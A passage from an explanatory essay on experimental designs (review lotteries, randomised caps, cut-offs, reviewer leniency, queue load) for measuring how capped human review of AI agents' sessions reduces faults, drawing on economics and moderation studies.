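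*Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (Jiang, Imai and Malani, 2020) suggests that crowding at local hospitals could reduce the benefit of insurance when many households have it. The company's problem is similar because every session competes for the same reviewers. The paper describes the trial differently, with offer rates of 90%, 70% and 50% across 436 villages. But it finds that an offer reduced hospital visits at the lowest rate and increased them at the highest. The two effects differed by 6.6 points, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 13.5. Higher spending and fewer visits could both be true if the visits were expensive, but noise is at least as likely an explanation.

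Hospital spending is also hard to analyse, because most households spend nothing and a few have very large bills. Ohnishi and Sabbaghi found that the estimators from the 2021 article performed poorly in simulations with this kind of outcome. The company wouldn't have this problem, because its outcome is just whether a session has a fault.

### Job counselling in France

A French experiment gives a clearer example of a programme that looks effective within a group but much less effective overall. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2012), Crépon, Duflo and colleagues studied intensive counselling for young graduates who had been out of stable work for at least six months. If counselling helps one person get a job that another would have had, comparing the two makes the counselling look more effective than it is.

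The researchers sorted 235 local job markets into 47 groups of five similar areas. Within each group, they randomly assigned one area to each rate of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. They offered counselling to that share of the area's eligible job seekers, chosen at random. About 35% of those with an offer enrolled, and nobody without an offer did.

The main analysis covers 11,806 people who didn't report having a job at the start. Eight months later:

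- People with an offer were 2.5 points more likely to have a long-term job than people without one in the same areas.
- People without an offer in those areas were 2.1 points *less* likely to have one than people in areas with no programme.

The net benefit of an offer was therefore about 0.4 points, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. An ordinary experiment would have produced an estimate of 2.5 points. The researchers could see where most of that gain came from because they included areas with no programme. The company could similarly include some teams with no reminders to check whether its reminders do harm.

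The evidence for displacement has some weaknesses. The 2.1 points are significant only at the 10% level, and for fixed-term contracts alone the loss was 1.3 points and not significant. The effect was concentrated among men, which the researchers hadn't expected and couldn't fully explain. But displacement was much larger, at 7.7 points, in weak job markets during the recession. Their theory predicted this, because competition matters more when there are fewer jobs.

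Crépon and colleagues also estimated the effect of counselling on the people who took it up. Compared with others in the same areas, it raised their chance of a long-term job by 5.7 percentage points. Compared with people in areas that had no programme, the gain was 3.6 percentage points, or 36 extra jobs per 1,000 participants. For every 1,000 participants, there were about 2,300 people in the same areas without counselling, who got an estimated 48 fewer jobs because of displacement. The net effect was a loss of 12 jobs, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a gain. By 12 months, the employment effects had disappeared.

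Getting from 5.7 to 3.6 also requires assuming that people who would accept counselling lose as much from displacement as people who wouldn't. The researchers note that this could fail, for example if those who accept search hardest and so have more to lose from competition. The company would need a similar assumption to combine its direct and spillover effects for compliers. That assumption would fail if agents working on risky tasks responded more to the expectation of review than agents doing routine work.

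The experiment was less successful at measuring how displacement changes with programme size. Crépon and colleagues couldn't show that displacement was worse in areas with a 75% assignment rate than in those with a 25% rate. Eligible graduates made up only 19% of young job seekers on average, so the higher rate assigned only another 9.5% of the people competing for jobs to the programme. The researchers therefore combined all the areas with a programme and compared them with the areas without one.

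Caps of 2%, 5% and 10% are also close together. If the company can include only a few teams, it would learn more from two caps that are far apart than from three close ones, though it would not learn what happens in between.

### Thirty teams is a small sample

The company has 30,000 sessions a month but only 30 teams, and the precision of the comparison between caps depends mostly on the number of teams. Some teams have harder tasks or better instructions, so their fault rates would differ even with the same cap. These differences cancel when the analyst compares sessions within a team, but not when the analyst compares teams. In the estimators Imai and colleagues propose, the uncertainty in spillover effects therefore comes entirely from variation between groups.

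Let J be the number of teams at each cap, n the number of sessions per team, σ_b² the variance of fault rates between teams, and σ_w² the variance within them. For the difference between two caps,

variance ≈ 2 × (σ_b² + σ_w²/n) ÷ J

Adding sessions per team shrinks only the second term in the brackets. If teams' underlying fault rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, then with ten teams at each cap and 1,000 sessions per team, the standard error is 1.4 points. That is almost as large as the 1.5-point overall effect the company wants to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the company would need about 69 teams at each cap, or about 64 if each team had 10,000 sessions.

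Jiang and colleagues made a similar calculation for a future version of the Indian trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting 5-point effects on hospital visits at the end of the study, researchers would need 400 villages for the direct effects and 857 for the spillovers. For visits measured midway through, when villages differed more from one another, they would need 803 and 2,230. Jiang and colleagues attribute the larger requirement for spillovers to the small share of villages in one of the groups, so a more even split would reduce it.

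The company can reduce the differences between teams by copying the French design, which compared areas of similar size with similar populations. It can also adjust for each team's fault rate before the experiment. A more ambitious option is to have each team spend a month at each cap (2%, 5% and 10%) in random order, so that the company can compare each team with itself. But if the agents remember corrections from a 10% month, they will make fewer faults in a 2% month that follows, so the company would have to reset their memory whenever the cap changes.

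### When the pools aren't separate

The two-stage design assumes that nothing done in one pool affects another. Crépon and colleagues argued that this was reasonable because French job seekers were not very mobile. Only 17% of the eligible young people who found a job in a given quarter had to move for it. The results also held when they left out a region dominated by Lille, where areas with and without the programme were next to each other. Any spillover between areas would have made displacement look smaller than it was.

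AI agents can share information much more easily than French job seekers can move house. If all 30 teams' agents use the same memory, a correction from a team with a 10% cap also helps the teams with a 2% cap. Suppose the whole team-wide improvement in the invented results came from stored corrections. If all teams shared those corrections equally, the comparison between teams would no longer show that improvement, and the estimated benefit of going from 5% to 10% would fall from 15 faults per 1,000 sessions to 5. The company would conclude that extra review isn't worth much, even though it had helped every team.

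Separate memories solve this, and the company should also make sure no reviewer works for teams with different caps. Training is harder to separate. If the company trains one new model on corrections from every team and gives it to all of them, the company is effectively a single pool, so adding teams or sessions doesn't help. To measure how the cap affects training, the company would have to train separate versions of the model on corrections from teams with different caps, and each version would count as one observation.

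## When is it better to randomise review itself?

The invented company uses reminders because its reviewers choose what to open. If its software controlled the review queue, the company could randomise review itself. Each day the software would draw 50 of the 1,000 sessions at random, and reviewers would look at only those 50.

The cap on reviews is a good reason to assign them by lottery. J-PAL's *How to Randomize*, a lecture from a research network that runs randomised trials of social programmes, suggests a lottery when a programme has more eligible people than places. Reviews are similarly scarce here, since the company has 20 sessions for every review.

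The analysis is also simpler than it was for reminders:

average effect of review = fault rate among winners − fault rate among losers

Suppose 6% of winners and 12% of losers have a fault. Review then lowers the chance of a fault by an average of 6 percentage points across all 1,000 sessions. The company doesn't need to assume monotonicity, and it needs fewer than half as many sessions as the best design with reminders. It still has to hide the result of the draw from the agents, pause winners and losers for the same time, and freeze any shared memory.

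The effect is smaller than the −20 from reminders because a lottery also covers routine work, where review has little to prevent.

For the same reason, a lottery prevents fewer faults. If reviewers choose all 50 sessions and each review lowers the chance of a fault by 20 percentage points, they prevent 10 faults a day, while 50 random reviews prevent 3. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) describe a field experiment with an Indian environmental regulator. They doubled the inspection rate for some industrial plants and assigned the extra inspections at random, but those plants complied only slightly more. In simulations based on the experiment, they estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. A company that ran only a lottery could therefore badly underestimate what its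 reviewers achieve when they choose for themselves.

### Winners who don't get a review

Many US charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, use lotteries to allocate scarce places. Winning gets a child an offer, which is an encouragement because the family can decline it. As Angrist, Santos and Tecchio (2025) explain in *One Instrument, Many Treatments*, researchers use the random offer as an instrument for enrolment to estimate the effect of attending on children who enrolled because of the offer.

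The company's lottery would work the same way if reviewers sometimes ran out of time. Suppose they review only 45 of the 50 winners, and the fault rate is 6.6% among all winners and 12% among losers. The analyst should keep the five unreviewed winners in the comparison and divide the difference in fault rates by the first stage of 0.9, which gives −5.4 ÷ 0.9 = −6 points. This is the effect for sessions that would be reviewed if they won, which make up about 90% of those in the lottery.

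What a lottery measures also depends on what happens to the agents that lose it. Angrist and colleagues point out that a charter school's offer may draw a child away from another charter school, possibly one of a different type or quality. Similarly, the employee who launched an agent might glance through its output after it loses the lottery. The lottery would then estimate how much a formal review adds to that glance.

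### When does the company still need a nudge?

A lottery requires somebody with the authority to assign reviews. Volunteer maintainers of open-source software choose their own work, so a researcher can only suggest which changes they look at. Similarly, a company can remind customers who use an agent for their own projects to check its work, but can't make them do it.

A nudge is also useful if withholding review is unacceptable. Heard, O'Toole and colleagues (2017), in *Real-World Challenges to Randomization and Their Solutions*, give the example of US food assistance. Researchers can't deny it to people entitled to it, but they can randomise letters or phone calls that encourage people to apply.

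Their guide adds that an encouragement design needs an undersubscribed programme, because otherwise too few eligible people would be left to encourage. A capped review programme is not literally undersubscribed, since reviewers have no spare time, but the company still has 950 unreviewed sessions a day to which a reminder could move a review.

The cap also weakens the ethical objection to a lottery, since 950 sessions go unreviewed either way. But many companies would refuse to stop a reviewer from opening a session that looks dangerous just because it lost the lottery.

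### A mixed design

The company can assign only some of its reviews by lottery. Heard and colleagues give Oregon's Medicaid lottery as an example. The state kept covering the groups that already qualified and used the lottery to fill 10,000 new places for uninsured adults.

For the company, a day would go like this:

1. The software applies a fixed rule to pick out the 20 sessions that must get a review. These stay out of the experiment.
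2. It draws 15 of the other 980 sessions by lottery. Riskier sessions can have a higher chance of winning, as long as the software records each session's chance.
3. Reviewers look at all 15 winners, even those that seem dull.
4. They spend the remaining 15 reviews on any other sessions they like.
5. The analyst compares winners with losers, weighting each session by its chance of ending up in its group.

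Suppose 230 of the 980 sessions have a high risk score. To begin with, ignore the 15 reviews that the reviewers allocate themselves:

| | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in the draw | 230 | 750 |
| Winners | 10 | 5 |
| Chance of winning | 1 in 23 | 1 in 150 |
| Fault rate among winners | 15% | 4% |
| Fault rate among losers | 30% | 6% |

Review lowers the fault rate by 15 percentage points in one group and 2 in the other. But if the analyst pools the groups, the fault rate is 11.3% among winners and 11.5% among losers, so review seems to do almost nothing. This happens because two-thirds of the winners have high scores, compared with less than a quarter of the losers.

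The weights correct for this. With Y as before, p as a session's chance of winning and N as the number of sessions in the draw,

average effect = (1/N) × [sum of Y/p over winners − sum of Y/(1 − p) over losers]

Each high-score winner represents 23 sessions and each low-score winner represents 150. The formula gives 6.6% − 11.6% = −5 percentage points, which is the correct average for the 980 sessions.

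The analyst should keep the 15 sessions that reviewers choose for themselves among the losers, because dropping them would remove the riskiest losers but not the equally risky winners. About 1.6% of the losers then have a review, so the mixed design is an encouragement design with a first stage of about 98 points, compared with 3.6 for the reminders in the displacement example. Dividing the difference in average outcomes between winners and losers by the first stage gives the average effect on sessions that reviewers wouldn't have picked anyway.

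Detecting a 5-point effect takes roughly 300 lottery reviews, or 20 days at 15 a day. The loss in prevented faults is modest. The lottery reviews prevent 1.6 faults a day, compared with 3 if reviewers had chosen those 15 sessions too and each review had lowered the chance of a fault by 20 points.

### Tax audits and AI research

Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, developed a similar design with the US tax authority, the IRS. The IRS runs one set of audits on people who probably owe more tax, and a separate set on about 15,000 random returns a year to estimate total under-reporting. The proposed method combines the two. It audits the returns with the highest predicted under-reporting, then draws the rest of the audit sample at random, with known probabilities that rise with predicted risk. Weighting by those probabilities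 gives an unbiased estimate of total under-reporting.

Favouring risky tax returns more strongly brings in more money but makes the estimate noisier, so Henderson and colleagues include an option to set a minimum probability of selection. The company might want a minimum too, because one more fault among its five low-score winners would move that day's estimate by 15 points.

The IRS method estimates how much tax people fail to report, not how an audit changes their behaviour. A return that is certain to be audited helps estimate unreported tax but, like the company's mandatory sessions, it doesn't help measure the effect of review.

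*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that AI companies have independent auditors question researchers about work that AI helped to produce, to check that some responsible human understands it. The auditors would have a fixed number of audits and considerable discretion over how to use them, but would ideally choose a portion at random. They could normally drop an audit during preparation if they decided it wasn't worthwhile, but they would have to go ahead with any random audits that policy required.

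That last rule would also help the company, because it stops reviewers from skipping projects that are drawn but seem dull. But Bodkin and colleagues want random audits for detecting problems and tracking trends. If researchers failed to understand a quarter of their projects, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one such case. A lab that wanted to learn whether the audits improve later work would also have to follow the projects that it could have drawn but didn't.

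When sessions are drawn at random for review, it is easy to forget to record the ones that weren't drawn. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, studied workplaces in California that the government had picked at random for inspection. Injuries fell by 9.4% compared with uninspected workplaces, with a 95% interval from 2.1% to 17.7%. But according to a U.S. Department of Labor review with the same title, the researchers didn't have the list from which the government had drawn the workplaces. They had to match 409 inspected firms with 409 similar ones, so the review rated the causal evidence as only moderate. The company can avoid this problem by saving the full list of sessions, with each one's chance of being selected, before each draw.

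Some managers will dislike spending any reviews on routine sessions. Crepon (2016), in *How to Randomize*, suggests "randomization in the bubble" for partners who are unwilling to randomise among everyone eligible. The company could let reviewers take the 40 sessions that worry them most, then assign the last 10 reviews at random among the next 100 in line. The result would apply to the sessions that a slightly higher cap would reach, though not to the whole pool. The company needs that result before it hires more reviewers.

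### Comparing sessions near a cut-off

Sometimes a researcher can't randomise anything and has only the logs. If the software sends every session with a risk score above 0.80 to a reviewer, sessions at 0.79 and 0.81 should be about equally risky, but only those at 0.81 get a review. A regression discontinuity design compares outcomes just above and just below the cut-off. If some sessions above the cut-off aren't reviewed, or some below it are, the analyst divides the jump in faults by the jump in the review rate, as with reminders. The main assumption is that nothing else relevant changes at the cut-off. The estimate applies only to sessions close to the cut-off.

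Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) used this method on 412 million Facebook comments in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*. Facebook's software scored comments for violence and incitement, hid those above one threshold, and deleted those above a higher one. For people with no recent violations, having a comment deleted reduced the number of their comments that Facebook hid or deleted over the next seven days by 0.12, about half the average of 0.23 for people just below the deletion threshold.

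Some of the fall in violations came from people posting less, since deletion also cut their posts and comments by 4.6 over the week, from an average of 13. After 28 days the effect on posting was no longer statistically significant, but violations were still lower, so people also seem to have changed what they wrote. Hiding comments had no significant effect on either measure.

Deletion also reduced later violations by other people in threads with 20 or fewer comments, which shows that correcting one participant can affect others in the same conversation.

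Facebook's software can delete every comment above its threshold, but human reviewers can check only a limited number of sessions. Suppose 100 sessions score above 0.80 and reviewers have time for 50. If they start with the highest scores, hardly any session at 0.81 gets a review, and the jump in the chance of review at the cut-off nearly disappears. The company could instead review the top 50 scores in each day's batch, which puts the cut-off at the 50th score. The cut-off would then change from day to day, so the analyst would have to compare sessions within the same day, and only a few would be close enough to the cut-off to use.

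In *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020) studied a setting closer to human review. Software on 23 language editions of Wikipedia flagged edits when their predicted risk of damage crossed a threshold. Moderators undid flagged edits more often, especially those by established editors. A flag can therefore change what human reviewers do, but it may make them more suspicious as well as get their attention. For the company, the added suspicion would violate the exclusion restriction.

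A company that can set its own cut-off should usually randomise review for some sessions. For example, it could review every session scoring above 0.85 and choose by lottery among those scoring between 0.75 and 0.85.

### Comparing reviewers

Another approach uses differences in how often reviewers open sessions. If the company assigns sessions to reviewers more or less at random, and one reviewer opens 7% of hers while another opens 3%, the analyst can use the assignment as a nudge.

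In *Leniency Designs*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025) apply this approach to 32,514 first-time patent applications by US startups. Within a specialist unit of the patent office, applications go to examiners almost at random, and some examiners approve more than others. They estimate that approval raised a firm's chance of a later successful application by 26 percentage points, with a standard error of 5. An ordinary regression gave 22 points.

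When there are many reviewers, including a session in its own reviewer's review rate brings back some of the selection bias, because opening a risky session raises that rate. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues leave each case out when they calculate its examiner's approval rate. In the patent data, a common method that doesn't leave the case out gave standard errors three to four times smaller, which made its estimates look more precise than they were.

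The design also needs some form of monotonicity, which failed in the Philadelphia court data. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues show that a weaker version is enough. For the company, the weaker version means that the reviewers who would open a given session must, on average, open more sessions overall than the reviewers who wouldn't.

The exclusion restriction is a bigger problem. It is plausible for patents because examiners mostly approve or reject, and probably have little direct effect on a firm's later inventions. The company's reviewers write corrections, so who reviews a session matters as well as whether anyone does. A cap makes this worse because a reviewer with fixed hours can open more sessions only by spending less time on each, so the reviewers with the highest review rates may give the worst reviews. The analyst would then be comparing many hurried reviews with a few careful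 ones.

### Comparing busy and quiet times

The last option uses the queue. A session that arrives when reviewers have a backlog is less likely to get a prompt review than an identical one that arrives when they are free.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output, gives a simple formula for how a backlog builds up under a cap:

Q(t + 1) = max(0, Q(t) + A(t) − K)

Q(t) is the hours of review waiting at the start of period t, A(t) is the hours of review that new work requires, and K is the cap. With a cap of 100 hours a week, a week of new work that needs 130 hours of review leaves a backlog of 30 hours. The backlog doesn't shrink until a week's new work needs less than 100 hours.

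The analyst has to assume that the backlog is unrelated to how risky a session is, and that it affects the session only through review. Both assumptions are doubtful. A product launch could fill the queue and also produce unusually risky work. Reviewers with a long queue may rush, and a late correction may reach an agent that has already moved on. Using only the backlog left over from earlier weeks would help, because this week's work didn't cause it, but reviewers would still be in a hurry.

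Nobody seems to have published a study of moderation that uses measured queue load this way. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) comes closest. It uses delays by human moderators on ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit. In about 40% of cases, moderators took more than two hours to remove a comment that broke the rules, and some users posted again in the meantime.

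The researchers compared each user's last comment before the removal with their first one after it. They made the same comparison for a similar user whose removal came slightly later, so that any change due to time alone would show up in both. They had 775 matched cases for comments in other discussions and 1,139 for comments in the same discussion. Users broke the rules less often after a removal in both settings, and the matched users showed no similar fall. Removals had no clear effect on swearing.

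The comparison group was important because users' rule-breaking had been rising before the removed comment, and it might have fallen afterwards even if no moderator had acted. An analyst who compared an agent's work before and after a review would have the same problem.

The study assumes that the length of the delay is unrelated to how the user would behave. This would be wrong if moderators dealt with the worst users first, although the two groups broke the rules at similar rates before the removal. Under a tight cap, good reviewers should put the worst cases first, so the assumption would be harder to defend in the company's data.

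### The designs compared

The table includes the design that randomises caps across teams, since only that one measures what a higher cap does to a whole team.

| Design | What the company must control | What it estimates | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random reminders | Which outputs get a reminder | Average effect on outputs whose review status the reminder changes | The reminder affects the outcome directly, and a small first stage magnifies the bias |
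| Review lottery | The whole review queue | Average effect on every output in the draw | Reviewers skip winners or open losers |
| Mixed design | Part of the queue, and each output's chance of winning | Average effect on outputs that are neither mandatory nor picked by reviewers | Outputs with a tiny chance of winning make the estimate noisy |
| Random caps across teams | Each team's cap | Overall effect of more review on a team | Too few teams, or teams that share a memory |
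| Risk-score cut-off | Nothing new, if reviewers already follow a cut-off | Effect on outputs close to the cut-off | Reviewers run out of time before they reach those outputs |
| Differences between reviewers | Nothing new, if assignment to reviewers is close to random | Weighted average effect on outputs that some reviewers would open and others wouldn't | Reviewers also differ in skill and speed |
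| Swings in queue load | Nothing new, but it needs a log of the backlog | Effect on outputs that get a review only when the queue is short | Busy periods bring different work and worse reviews |
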